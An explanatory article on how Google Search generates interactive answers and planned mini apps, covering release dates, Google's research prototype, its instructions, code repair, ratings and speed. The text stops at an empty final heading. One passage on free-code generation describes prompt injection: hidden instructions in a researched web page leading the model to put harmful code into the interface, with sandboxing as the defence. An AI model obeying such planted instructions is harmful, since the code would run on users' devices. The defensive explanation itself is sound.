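# How Google Search builds interactive answers and mini apps on the results page

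## What Google announced and what it has released

Generative UI is an interface that an AI model creates for a single request, instead of filling in a fixed design. Google Search has offered it in some form since November 2025. *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026), published on 19 August, gives an example from school chemistry. A search for "ph scale" can return a scale from acids to alkalis that the user operates on the page. If the user then asks to see citrus fruits, Search can build another version with the fruits plotted along it. Verma is a product manager at Google, so the example shows what the company intends the feature to do, and a different search may well return something plainer.

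The two answers appear in different parts of Search. The scale is inside an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of some results pages. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes an AI Overview as a snapshot of key information with links for reading further.

The citrus version appears in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Users can open AI Mode directly or reach it from an AI Overview. Google's January 2026 post *Just ask anything* introduced the second route, in which the user types a follow-up question under the overview and AI Mode answers it, keeping the earlier context.

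Gemini, Google's family of AI models, produces the answers in both places. Each model has a version number and a name, such as "Flash" for models built for speed or "Pro" for models that have generally been slower and more capable. "Pro" is also the name of a subscription. Google AI Pro and the more expensive Google AI Ultra are paid plans that let subscribers use Google's models earlier or more heavily, and much of the release history below depends on who had one of these plans.

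Google says Antigravity, its platform for agentic coding, powers the generated interfaces in Search. In agentic coding, an AI model plans, writes and revises code over several steps with little human direction.

### The announcement of 19 May 2026

Google announced changes to Search at I/O, its annual developer conference. *A new era for AI Search*, the company's main post on the announcements, covers three sets of changes with different timetables. Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default model in AI Mode for everyone worldwide on the day of the announcement, and Google promised the other two sets for later. Google said AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users a year after its debut.

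Google's first promise was that Search would answer one-off questions in a format suited to each, assembling the answer in real time from parts such as interactive visuals, tables, graphs and simulations. A user might ask about astrophysics or how a watch works. Google said these generative UI capabilities would reach everyone in Search that summer, free of charge. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the example of a question about how the planets move in relation to one another, which might produce a partly interactive model of the planets orbiting the sun.

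Google's second promise was that Search would write custom dashboards or trackers, which it compared to mini apps, for tasks that people return to, such as planning a wedding or managing a home move. Its example was a fitness tracker that draws on reviews, live maps and local weather, and that the user reopens every week. Google said people would be able to build these "in the coming months", starting with Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. It gave no date for anyone else and did not say that mini apps would ever be free. In late November 2026, Google advertised interactive visuals on its product page for Search but did not mention mini apps there.

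Some press coverage did not clearly separate custom answers from mini apps. According to TechSpot's *Google is remaking Search in ChatGPT's image* (2026), free users could build planners or trackers with custom graphics, while subscribers would get more complex mini apps. In its post, however, Google included trackers in the mini app offer and said everyone would get custom answers to questions for free. The difference matters to users who want to return later and find their earlier entries, because Google promised this only for mini apps.

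"Information agents", a third item from the same post, are also easy to confuse with mini apps. They run in the background, watch the web for changes and send the user updates, for instance when an apartment that meets their requirements comes on the market. Google said it would release them that summer, first to Pro and Ultra subscribers.

### How generative UI reached users

The free offer in May widened access to a feature that Search already had. Reid (2025), Google's head of Search, announced generative UI in AI Mode in *Google Search with Gemini 3* on 18 November 2025, the day Google introduced the Gemini 3 models. Subscribers to the Pro and Ultra plans in the United States could select "Thinking" from a menu in AI Mode to have Gemini 3 Pro answer their question. The model would lay out a response with images, tables and grids, and if it determined that an interactive tool would help,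 it would write one and add it to the response. Reid's examples included a mortgage calculator for comparing two loans and a simulation of the three-body problem, which concerns how three objects move under one another's gravity. In the simulation, the user can change the variables and watch the paths respond.

Generative UI "usually produces a custom visual layout" (Search Engine Journal, *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*, 2026). It includes a tool or simulation only when the model determines that one would help, so a user with access to the feature may still get pictures and tables with nothing to operate.

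Reid also pointed readers to Google's research on generative UI. That research tested a prototype separate from the product in Search, so its results do not measure what Search users receive.

It is less clear who could use the feature between that launch and the following summer, because two of Google's statements seem to conflict. In December 2025, Google opened Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode to everyone in the United States, with higher limits for subscribers, and said it could produce interactive tools and simulations. But in June 2026, Google's post *4 ways soccer fans can catch every moment of the tournament* described generative UI as "currently available for AI Mode Pro and Ultra subscribers". McNeal (2026) reported the June statement on the 9th, in *AI Mode in Google Search will soon let everyone build interactive diagrams*, and also took it to mean that other users were still waiting for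 access.

Most likely, access to the feature depended on access to the model. 9to5Google noted in June that the interactive elements appeared when people used the Pro models in AI Mode. If Google had by then restricted those models to subscribers again, both statements were true when the company made them, but the June post mentions no such restriction. Google may instead have meant a newer version of the feature. Its *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes the summer release as "Generative UI with Antigravity", and the December post predates that pairing. Google has not said which explanation is correct.

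Google changed the model again in the autumn. On 12 November, Stein (2026), the vice president of product for Search, announced in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that Google was bringing Hydrogen, a model from its next generation, to Search worldwide. The same day, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that Hydrogen had become the default in AI Mode for all users, and that Google was also using it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews.

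| Date | What happened | Who had access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Generative UI arrived in AI Mode with Gemini 3 Pro | Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US | Reid |
| December 2025 | Google widened access to Gemini 3 Pro, including its interactive tools | Everyone in the US, with higher limits for subscribers | Google |
| 19 May 2026 | Google promised generative UI to everyone, free, that summer | A promise only | Google |
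| June 2026 | Google repeated the summer promise | Pro and Ultra subscribers, by Google's account | Google |
| 19 August 2026 | Google confirmed the worldwide launch in AI Mode and the start of the release in AI Overviews | AI Mode users worldwide, in English; an unstated share of AI Overviews users | Verma |
| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen became the AI Mode default and took the hardest AI Overviews questions | All AI Mode users; languages for interactive tools unclear | Stein; Southern |

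By August, Google had delivered most of what it promised in May. Generative UI was available worldwide in AI Mode before the summer ended, but only to people searching in English rather than to "everyone." The evidence on price is indirect. Verma's post mentions no subscription requirement for generative UI, but it also doesn't call the feature free, although it uses that word for the practice quizzes that Google launched at the same time. Given the May promise, the worldwide launch most plausibly ended the subscription requirement.

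### What remained unfinished after August

Google has not confirmed that it has finished releasing generative UI in AI Overviews. Verma wrote that it had "started rolling out" there, whereas the quizzes were already available worldwide in English in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. The release in AI Overviews matters more than the one in AI Mode because AI Overviews have a larger audience and appear on ordinary results pages without users having to choose them.

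Reports conflict on when the rollout in AI Overviews would finish. Search Engine Journal reported on 19 August that Google expected full availability "within the coming weeks". Verma's post gives no such forecast for generative UI, but it uses almost the same phrase about a homework helper in Lens, Google's camera search tool. On 21 August, Search Engine Journal noted that the announcement did not specify when the rollout in AI Overviews would be complete. Google does not appear to have announced its completion since then. Its November product page advertises interactive visuals "right in Search" without distinguishing AI Overviews from AI Mode, so it does not show whether the rollout is finished. A person who searches for "ph scale" and sees only text may not have the feature yet, or the model may have selected a text answer that time.

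It is also unclear which languages the interactive tools support. The August launch was in English. In November, Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* that users could expect more images, comparison tables and interactive tools in every language that AI Mode supports. But Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026), which follows Google's post closely, applies the claim about languages only to Hydrogen's better understanding of what people write. It lists "custom tools" separately, among the ways in which answers were becoming more visual. Hydrogen could understand questions in Portuguese better without Google having enabled generated simulations in Portuguese. So far, Google's statements clearly support only worldwide availability in English.

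It has become harder to tell which model is behind any one interface. Between Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default in May, and Hydrogen in November, Google gave paying users of AI Mode at least two other models. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Gemini 3.8 Flash In AI Mode* (2026) reported the arrival of Gemini 3.8 Flash for subscribers on 2 September, a couple of weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was at first available only to Ultra subscribers. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 16 November that Google had extended Carbon to Pro subscribers and stopped showing the model's name at the top of AI Mode.

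In AI Overviews, Google uses Hydrogen only for the hardest questions, so a search as simple as "ph scale" may go to another model. Two people comparing their results in December 2026 could be seeing output from different models, and the AI Mode header doesn't label which model was used. A test of the feature from the summer may describe a model that Search no longer uses by default.

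## Deciding when a question needs an interface

Google generates custom visuals and mini apps by piecing together sources from across the web, and says it does so because people's questions have changed. Robby Stein, Google's product head for Search, told CNN in May 2026 that questions had become longer and more difficult, and that they "no longer have a clear response anywhere on the internet" (Eadicicco, *AI is changing the internet forever. Here's how*).

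A question may have no clear answer online because the facts are spread across different pages, because the answer depends on the user's own circumstances, or because nobody knows the answer. In the last case, a better interface won't supply it.

### Scattered facts, personal circumstances and unknown answers

Someone choosing between two e-ink tablets may find the battery life on a manufacturer's page, the complaints in a forum and the price at a shop. Search can put these together even if no page has compared the two tablets. It does this with "query fan-out", which Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes as running several related searches at once and combining the results. The comparison can still be wrong if one of the pages is out of date.

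Other questions need a calculation, as in Reid's example of a mortgage calculator. The formula is public and the user supplies the inputs, so the answer can be correct even if no publisher has written about that particular loan. For a loan of size P, a monthly interest rate r and n monthly payments, the payment is P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). A $300,000 loan at 6% a year costs about $1,799 a month over 30 years, or $2,532 over 15. The shorter loan saves roughly $192,000 in interest.

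Stein gave a similar example in an earlier interview, CNN's *Google's Evolving Search with AI and Chatbots*. A student photographs a homework problem and asks about one step. Stein said it was very unlikely that anyone had written about that problem, but a model with knowledge of the subject can work through it.

Neither search nor simulation can tell the user an answer that isn't known yet. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) includes "Which team is going to win the MLB this year?" among its test prompts for Google's research prototype. Search could collect baseball results and injury reports, and a program could simulate the remaining games thousands of times, but the result would be a probability that depends on assumptions about how good each team is. Sliders would let the user change those assumptions, but a polished simulator could make a guess look more certain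 than it is.

Google has acknowledged a related problem with searches for which the web holds little good information, which it calls "data voids." It said in 2025 that it had tried to limit AI Overviews on such searches. This is compatible with Stein's later remark if he meant questions that may be new but whose parts have answers online. Combining sources can't fill a data void because the facts themselves are missing.

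### Why no publisher writes a page for each request

Often, no ready-made page answers a request with several conditions. Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* gives a sample query for a romantic restaurant on Saturday with intimate seating, candlelight, a cozy atmosphere, and pescatarian and vegetarian options.

Suppose a restaurant request has six conditions: neighborhood, day, cuisine, price, diet and atmosphere. If each has ten possible values and the user can combine them freely, there are 10⁶, or one million, different requests. A publisher producing one page a minute nonstop would need almost two years to cover them, and a seventh condition with ten values would raise the total to ten million.

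Conditions in real requests are rarely so independent. Expensive neighborhoods have fewer cheap restaurants, and nobody will ask for many of the combinations. A million therefore overstates the number of useful pages, though the realistic number is still far more than anyone would write.

However, a publisher doesn't need a page for each request, because the million combinations use only 60 values. A restaurant guide can record which of the 60 apply to each restaurant and let visitors choose from six menus, much as property and travel sites do. So even though articles can't cover every request, Google doesn't necessarily have to generate the answer. Generation has a clearer advantage when no site has recorded one of the conditions, or when different sites hold different parts of the answer. In the CNN interview, Stein described a search for restaurants in Nashville that suit a friend with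 an allergy, allow dogs and have outdoor seating. A restaurant guide might have filters for dogs and seating but no reliable information about the allergy.

Even then, the user may not need an interface. A list of three restaurants can be enough for someone who has already stated all their conditions. Controls become useful when the user wants to change the conditions and compare the results, as a borrower might with interest rates. With a text answer, the borrower has to ask again and wait for each new rate, whereas a calculator updates immediately.

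Google also generates interfaces for questions that the web already answers well. Any chemistry textbook covers Verma's two-word example, "ph scale". Stein mentioned a simulation of the Doppler effect, the change in pitch as a source of sound moves past a listener. Explanations of that effect are also easy to find. An interactive version can help because the user sees one quantity change in response to another. Stein's remark about missing answers explains planners and comparisons better than it explains these simulations.

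### What the data on queries shows

Google's evidence that people ask longer questions comes mainly from AI Mode. Based on internal data from the product's first year, Google reports that the average AI Mode query in the United States is three times as long as a traditional search. It also reports that both short and long queries are growing. Semrush, which sells search-marketing data, found a smaller difference, with about 7.2 words per query in AI Mode and 4 in traditional search.

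Neither comparison shows that the same people have started asking harder questions. People may choose AI Mode because they already have a complicated question. Stein told CNN that before AI Mode existed, some users typed "AI" at the end of a question to try to get an AI answer, and that this was one reason Google built it. Some of the long queries in AI Mode may have moved there from the ordinary search box.

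AI Mode also accounts for a small part of activity on Google. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* reported an analysis by SparkToro, an audience research company, which found that only 0.34% of searches led into AI Mode from January to April 2026. That figure may leave out people who opened AI Mode directly, and it predates the changes Google made in May.

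Semrush found a smaller shift in Google searches overall. Searches of 11 words or more rose from 3.27% to 5.37% of the total, Eadicicco reported. Conversational queries rose from 5% to 20%. The median query was still three words long.

Eadicicco's article doesn't give the method behind these query-length figures or their dates, and without the dates, readers can't tell how fast long searches are growing. For a separate finding about traffic from ChatGPT to Google, the article cites Semrush's analysis of one billion lines of US clickstream data (records of the pages people visit). Search Engine Land, which Semrush owns, reported that this analysis ran from October 2024 to February 2026 and used a panel of 200 million users. The query-length figures may come from the same data, but the article doesn't connect them.

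RealityMine's *AI-powered search* (2026) found the same trend on a smaller scale, using panels of users in the United States and Britain. Between May 2025 and the following spring, the average American search grew from 24 to 26 characters, and the share of searches longer than 30 characters rose by 17%. RealityMine also sorted searches by purpose, such as finding information, reaching a particular site or buying something. The mix hardly changed, and the company concluded that people were expressing the same needs in more conversational language.

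This finding is some evidence that people are not asking Google a new kind of question. But the categories are broad. "Best phone" and a detailed request for a phone with six particular features could both count as product research, so a shift from one to the other wouldn't show up.

Length is also a poor guide to whether an answer exists. Thousands of pages answer the 15-word query "Who was the president of the United States when people first walked on the moon", but nobody knows the answer to the three-word query "Next big earthquake". To test Stein's claim that clear answers no longer exist, researchers would have to take a random sample of queries and look for a page that answers each one. None of these figures comes from such a test, so they support what Stein said about length, but his statement is the only evidence that clear answers no longer exist.

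### How Search chooses an answer and a format

Google has said more about when an AI answer appears than about when that answer includes interactive elements. According to the 2025 document, Google shows an AI Overview when its systems expect the overview to add something to the ordinary results and have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. Google's *AI features and your website* told site owners that AI Overviews "often don't trigger".

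Stein told CNN that Google also tests AI Overviews on certain kinds of questions and measures whether people engage with them. If they don't, Google stops showing them for those questions and applies what it learned to similar searches. His example was a search for a new quarterback, where people preferred photos, articles and links to the player's social media pages. Google also adjusts some results for individual users, but Stein called this a "smaller adjustment", according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*.

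Engagement is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because people may leave without clicking after reading a correct answer, or click a lot because an interface confuses them. Stein said Google looks at many metrics, but he didn't list them. He was also talking about AI Overviews in general, before Google added interactive tools to them. Google may withdraw unused simulations in the same way, but his comments don't confirm it.

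The results users see fit Google's description fairly well. Ahrefs, another search-data company, found AI Overviews on about 46% of queries with seven or more words and 9.5% of single-word queries, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Many very short searches are just a way to reach a website, so an AI answer would get in the way. In data up to September 2024, Search Engine Land's *Surprising data* (2024) reported that 148 terms, mostly the names of sites, made up 15% of Google searches.

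AI Mode answers a much wider range of questions. When Google first tested it in March 2025, the company said AI Mode would generally return web links if confidence in an AI answer was low. Google described that as a precaution for the early test, so the threshold may have changed since.

Google lets the model choose the format, as Reid indicated when generative UI launched, and its designers guide that choice with written instructions. In a December 2025 podcast, which PPC Land covered in *Google deploys Gemini 3 in search with model designed interfaces*, Stein said Google could tell the model that for some information "you should consider graphing it", and give it a graphing library and a set of styles. Rhiannon Bell, who leads design for Search, said her team also writes instructions for deciding which information is primary and which secondary.

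PPC Land reports that earlier models needed extra training to learn when to insert a graph, whereas Gemini 3 could follow a written rule. Elsewhere, the article wrongly lists Anthropic's Claude models as part of the Gemini 3 family, so its direct quotations are more reliable than its paraphrases, but Stein's quoted words support the main point. An instruction to "consider" a graph leaves the choice to the model, which may add a graph to one answer but not to the answer to a similar question.

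Users can choose the format themselves instead of leaving it to the model. In the CNN interview, Stein advised asking AI Mode directly for a table or a visualization.

### When an interface only adds delay

Another of the prototype's test prompts, "Is 897 prime?", needs only a one-line answer. 897 is not prime because it equals 3 × 13 × 23.

Leviathan and colleagues reported that their prototype often took a minute or two to generate a page, though users could start on a partly finished page in about half that time. Either wait is far too long for a yes-or-no question, yet the model in an early version had instructions to build an app even for simple queries. Google describes Search as more selective. Stein said in the CNN interview that AI "is not helpful for a lot of things" and can be slower than ordinary results. Nick Fox, another Google executive, said in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking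 its search engine* (Smith, 2026) that people care about speed as well as accuracy.

Some people who ask whether 897 is prime might still want a tool. A student learning to test for primes could use one that tries possible divisors in turn and finds that 3 is a factor. But someone who only wants a yes or no might type the same words, and Search can't tell the two people apart from the query alone.

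Search could avoid delaying the answer by giving a short text response first and adding the tool afterward, or only when the user asks. It may already do some of this. According to PPC Land, Search marks the places where visual elements will appear and tells users that generation is continuing. If the text arrives first, an unnecessary tool still clutters the page but doesn't delay the answer. Google hasn't published figures for how long users wait for the text or the tool.

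## Writing the interface, step by step

Google has published much more about how its research prototype writes an interface than about how Search does. Leviathan and colleagues, who built the prototype at Google Research, published a long sample of the model's instructions and listed the programs that repair the model's code. For Search, Google has named the AI model and the coding platform and shown demonstrations, but it hasn't released the model's instructions.

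The prototype answers each request with one complete web page. The model receives the request along with system instructions, which describe how to respond to every request. It plans the page, searches for facts and writes the code, using HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the behavior. Small programs called post-processors then repair or complete the code, and the user's browser runs the result. In a November 2025 blog post, Leviathan and colleagues said the model was Gemini 3 Pro.

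### The tools on the server

A server gives the model access to web search, image search and image generation. The server returns search results to the model, which can use the facts in the page. Pictures can go straight to the browser. The model writes an image address that contains a search term or a description, and the server finds or generates the picture when the browser requests it.

Sending pictures directly saves time because the model doesn't have to wait for them, but the model then finishes the page without seeing them. If an image search for a hotel returns a photograph of the wrong building, the model can't replace it.

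The researchers told the model to generate pictures of generic scenes and world-famous landmarks, and to use image search for named people and less famous places. The image generator receives only the description in the address, not the rest of the page. For a children's story about an alien, the model therefore has to repeat the alien's full description, including its three eyes and silver clothes, in every image request. Otherwise the alien could look different in each picture.

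### The 3,000-word instructions

The published instructions are about 3,000 words long. They come from an early version of the prototype, so the version people later rated may have used different ones. The instructions begin with a "core philosophy" and six sample requests with the results the researchers wanted. They then give planning steps and a long technical section on details such as image addresses and page format. They end with the date and, if the user has shared it, the user's location.

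Under the core philosophy, the model should always build an application, so someone who asks for the time gets a working clock. It should avoid long text, and it must search before stating facts about real people, places or events. The researchers also banned placeholders, so the model has to remove any button it can't make work.

Some of the rules conflict. One forbids the model to simulate any data, yet a sample request for "ant colony" calls for a simulation of ants looking for food. A later rule partly resolves this by allowing realistic, self-contained data where outside data doesn't apply. Another rule bans external files other than Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages, but the audio section requires the model to load a music library, and one sample request needs Google Maps. A human developer would probably recognize these as exceptions, but a model might follow either rule.

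Leviathan and colleagues also tried replacing the short section on style with longer ones that specified colors and fonts. The model applied the chosen style to the whole page, including the pictures and icons it generated. A company could use this method to make all its generated pages look alike.

### A jogging route in seven steps

One of the six sample requests comes from a traveler who will stay at the InterContinental in Singapore and wants a sightseeing jog of up to 10 km. The researchers wanted the model to respond with an interactive map. They describe the finished map but don't show how the model produced it, so the account below applies their seven planning steps to the request.

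1. Interpret the query. The model decides whether it has to search and what kind of application would suit the request. Here it must search, because the traveler has named a real hotel, and the suitable application is a map.

2. Plan the application. The model settles the main functions and the design. The map should offer one to three routes that start and end near the hotel, pass some sights and stay within the distance limit. The traveler should be able to select or highlight a route.

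3. Plan the content. This step matters most for stories and games, which need plots and characters. For the jogger, the model might decide which sights belong on each route and what to write about them. Its planning notes stay out of the finished page.

4. Identify the data and pictures, and plan the searches. The model needs coordinates for the hotel and the sights, along with some details about each sight. It also chooses between finding and generating each picture. For this request, the researchers specified image search for the sights.

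5. Search. The model looks up the facts and follows up on what it finds. If the chain has more than one hotel in Singapore, for example, the model needs to find out which one the traveler means, or at least show which one it has assumed.

6. Brainstorm about 12 features. The researchers' description already includes the map, the route controls, markers and pictures for the sights, and an optional weather display. To reach a dozen, the model might add the length of each route, an estimated running time and the locations of drinking fountains.

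7. Discard weak or unverified features and include all the others. The fountains would have to go if the searches found no reliable locations for them. The running time could stay, because the page can calculate it from the distance and the jogger's pace. The instructions set no maximum for the features that survive this step, which favors crowded pages over simple ones.

The model then writes the page. To draw a route, it gives Google Maps a list of coordinates, and the map joins them with straight lines. These lines can be shorter than the route the jogger would actually run. If the lines between the sights add up to 8 km and the real streets are 30% longer, the jogger would run 10.4 km, which is over the limit. A routing service that follows streets and footpaths would avoid this problem, but the researchers' description doesn't specify how the model should calculate the distance.

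The weather has a similar limitation. The researchers told the model to get it from search, so the page would show the weather at the time of the search, which could change before the jogger sets out.

The model must also make the layout work on both phones and computers, and make links to other sites open in a new tab. It isn't allowed to use the browser's storage, so the page can't remember the traveler's chosen route for another visit. A mini app that people return to needs some other way to save their choices.

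If the traveler asks for a 5 km version, the model should modify the existing map instead of starting again. However, it still has to write out the whole page, so a small correction can take nearly as long to write as the first version, though the model may need fewer searches.

### Repairing the code

Before the page reaches the browser, post-processors correct mistakes that the model tends to make. Leviathan and colleagues briefly describe nine of these mistakes from an early prototype. The right-hand column below gives a likely consequence of each mistake if it isn't corrected.

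| What the post-processor does | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Replaces placeholder access keys with working ones, for services such as Google Maps | The map wouldn't load |
| Adds code that detects and reports errors in the user's browser | Developers might never learn that the page had failed |
| Fixes JavaScript errors that come from problems in parsing the model's output | The script could stop, leaving buttons that do nothing |
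| Fixes CSS errors where the model has left out Tailwind directives | Parts of the page could lose their styling |
| Fixes circular Tailwind dependencies, where two styles each rely on the other | The toolkit couldn't work out either style |
| Corrects special characters in HTML attributes | A quotation mark in a picture's description could end the description early |
| Removes citations that the model has put inside JavaScript | A citation in a list of coordinates could break the script |
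| Fixes common mistakes in the use of outside services, such as maps | A faulty request to the map service could fail |
| Fixes references to icons and other items that the model has invented | The page could show a blank space instead of an icon |

Unlike the other items, access keys and error reports help run the service. The model can write a placeholder without having the real key, and the post-processor fills in the key afterward.

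A small fixed program can correct a familiar mistake much faster than the model can rewrite the page. But it works only on mistakes the researchers have anticipated, and they acknowledge that faults in the HTML, CSS and JavaScript still occur occasionally. The nine programs correct code, not facts, so a page that wrongly gives a route as 12 km could pass through all of them unchanged.

Another way to repair a page is to run it, give the model any error messages and have it try again. The prototype's error reports could supply the messages, but the paper doesn't describe sending them back to the model.

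### Testing the instructions

To find out how much the instructions helped, Leviathan and colleagues compared pages that the model made using the full instructions, a minimal version, and a version without the core philosophy and its examples. The minimal version covered only how to search for images, generate them and produce valid HTML.

People compared the resulting pages in pairs, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo scores. A larger gap between two scores means that people prefer the higher-rated option more often. The researchers did this for two sets of prompts, one from LMArena, where people compare chatbots, and one they wrote to represent searches for information.

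| Instructions | Elo score, LMArena prompts | Elo score, information-seeking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1553 | 1551 |
| Minimal | 1496 | 1488 |
| Without the philosophy | 1451 | 1460 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a tie as half a win. The full instructions, which run to roughly 3,000 words, lead the minimal ones by 57 points on the LMArena prompts, so they should win about 58% of the time, a modest gain for their length. The researchers remarked that the model did reasonably well with minimal instructions.

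The three scores in each column average 1,500 because each version was compared only with the other two. A score of 1,553 here can't be compared with the Elo scores from the paper's other tests, where the competitors were different.

Oddly, the minimal instructions beat the version without the philosophy, even though that version still contained far more guidance. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model given pages of formatting rules and no stated goal concentrates on the rules, whereas a model given few instructions relies on what it already knows about good web pages. The missing examples may also matter, but the researchers removed them along with the philosophy, so the test can't separate the two effects.

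Chance may also explain part of the minimal version's lead, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 56% on the LMArena prompts and 54% on the others. If each pair of versions received around 200 judgments, as in the paper's main comparison, a 54% result could easily arise by luck. But the versions ranked in the same order on both sets of prompts, so luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern.

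### Fixed widgets, assembled components and free code

The prototype's model writes its code freely. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* describes two other ways to generate an interface, which are more restricted and give developers more control.

In the most restricted approach, the model chooses a prebuilt widget from a library and fills in the details. Leviathan and colleagues call this "Templated UI". A route widget, for example, might accept a list of stops and a distance. Developers can test the widget thoroughly in advance, and it will look the same every time. But the model can't offer an ant colony simulation unless somebody has already built one.

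In a middle approach, the model writes a description of the interface as structured data, for example a map above a row of photo cards. A separate program reads the description and draws the page from approved components. Google's open-source toolkit A2UI works this way, and the same description can produce an interface on the web, Android or iOS. The model can combine the components in new ways, but their behavior depends on what developers have built.

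With free code, the model can create almost anything that a browser can run, including the ants. Google Cloud emphasizes the security risk. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the model reads while researching an answer, the model might follow them and put harmful code into the interface, where it would run on the user's device. The usual protection is a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach.

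The prototype's instructions forbid the code from accessing any surrounding page. The paper doesn't describe a sandbox, which would be stronger protection because a model can fail to follow instructions.

Accessibility is also harder when the model writes its own code, because it has to add labels for screen readers each time. When the model supplies only structured data, the program that draws the page can add those labels automatically.

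A single product can use more than one approach. Google launched two experiments in its Gemini chatbot app in November 2025. In "dynamic view", Gemini codes a custom interface for each prompt. The other experiment produces a "magazine-style view" that users adjust with sliders and filters (9to5Google, 2025).

### Why generation takes a minute or two

Free code is slow partly because it is long. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally produce them one after another. At 150 tokens a second, the code alone for a 10,000-token page would take about 67 seconds, while a 500-token description for a program to draw would take just over three. These figures are illustrative, but 67 seconds is in line with the minute or two that the prototype often needed. Planning and searching add to the wait.

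Streaming roughly halved the wait by letting the browser display the first part of a page while the model is still writing the rest. A timeline can be useful as soon as its first entries appear. The jogging map might benefit less, because the published instructions require maps to start only after the browser has loaded the page's full structure. The traveler could read an introduction early but would have to wait for the map.

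Leviathan and colleagues suggest speculative decoding to reduce the time further. A small, fast model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them together. When the draft is good, the large model accepts several tokens in about the time it would have taken to write one. Code contains many predictable sequences, so it should suit speculative decoding. The paper gives no measurements of how much time this method would save.

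Reusing earlier work could save even more. Google Cloud recommends that developers store generated interfaces and reuse them for similar requests. Many students search for "ph scale", so one good interactive scale could serve all of them. Reuse would help less with a request for a 10 km jog from the same Singapore hotel, because few people will ask for one and the model would have to write most of that page from scratch.

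### What Google has disclosed about Search

In their blog post, Leviathan and colleagues wrote that generative UI was rolling out and that their research "comes to life today" in the Gemini app's dynamic view and in Search's AI Mode. They described dynamic view as "built upon our generative UI implementation", but didn't say which parts of the prototype Google had used in Search. People from the Search team worked on the research, so Search and the prototype probably share some methods, but the post doesn't establish that Search uses the same instructions or post-processors.

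At least one of the prototype's rules can't apply unchanged in Search. The published instructions call for an application in response to every request, whereas in Search the model decides whether to build one. The prototype also produces a whole web page, while Stein described the new ability in November 2025 as creating the "overall response layout" within AI Mode (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

In May 2026, Google said it was bringing Antigravity and the coding abilities of Gemini 3.5 Flash to Search. Antigravity is best known as a set of tools for software developers. Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* that the "harness" inside Antigravity would also power agent features in Search. A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out a task over several steps.

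Kilpatrick said each Google product adapts the harness to its own needs, but he guessed that about 80% of it stays the same across products. His examples were AI Studio and the Gemini app, so it isn't clear what Google changed for Search. The Search version presumably has to finish in far fewer steps, because a search user expects a quick answer, while a developer may let a coding agent work for hours.

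The most detailed account of those steps comes from Turing Post, a newsletter whose writer Google invited to its May conference. It reports that in a demonstration, Search planned the answer, decided which components it needed, researched the topic, wrote the code and ran it in a secure container, an isolated environment for running software. Gradient Flow's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) describes a demonstration that started with a student's question about astrophysics and ended with an interactive simulator of gravitational waves.

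Search plans and researches before coding, much like the prototype, but its use of a container may be a difference. In the prototype, the finished page runs directly in the user's browser, and the paper mentions no earlier trial run. If Search first runs the code in the container on Google's servers, it could find errors and have the model correct them before the user sees anything, though each round of correction would lengthen the wait. Google hasn't explained whether the container is used this way or only isolates the code from other systems.

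Google's description of the output also leaves open which approach Search uses. In its May announcement, Google said Search would create custom layouts by "assembling components" in real time, which sounds like the middle approach, where a model arranges parts that developers have built. But Google also said Search would generate custom tools with agentic coding, which points to free code. *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026), Google's recap, promised "entire experiences" as well as layouts and visuals.

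Both descriptions would fit a mixed system, in which Search uses ready-made components for tables and graphs and has the model write new code only for something unusual, such as the gravitational wave simulator. Stein's earlier comments about giving the model a graphing library and a set of styles also suggest that it doesn't write everything from scratch. A mixed system would be faster than the prototype for many questions, because the model would have less code to write. Google hasn't confirmed that Search works this way.

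The change of model may also have saved time. Kilpatrick said Gemini 3.5 Flash was better at coding than any Pro model the company had released. If so, Google could switch to it from the slower Gemini 3 Pro without making the code worse.

Google's public remarks about speed in Search are vague. In August, Verma wrote that a user could "quickly" get an interactive pH scale, but Search Engine Journal's *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (2026) pointed out that the research paper contains no timings for the Search features. In November, Google advertised responses from Gemini 4 Hydrogen "at the speed of Search", but it was describing Hydrogen's answers in general, including simple text answers, which are much quicker to produce than simulations. By December 2026, Search had changed its default model twice and added Antigravity, so the prototype's minute or two is a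 poor estimate of its speed.

Hydrogen's arrival also makes the May description less certain. Google announced Antigravity in Search together with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is no longer the default in AI Mode. The November product page's description of interactive visuals mentions neither Antigravity nor a particular model. Google may have kept the same harness and changed only the model. Kilpatrick expects models to take over much of the work that harnesses now do, so how the work is split between them could change again without any visible difference on the results page.

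## Building a mini app that the user keeps

Google does not appear to have released mini apps by early December 2026, more than six months after announcing them. It has named some of the sources that its main example, a fitness tracker, would use, but it hasn't explained how the tracker would store what the user enters. The tracker needs this storage because, unlike a one-off visual, it would be useless if it lost everything when the user closed it.

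### Release and price

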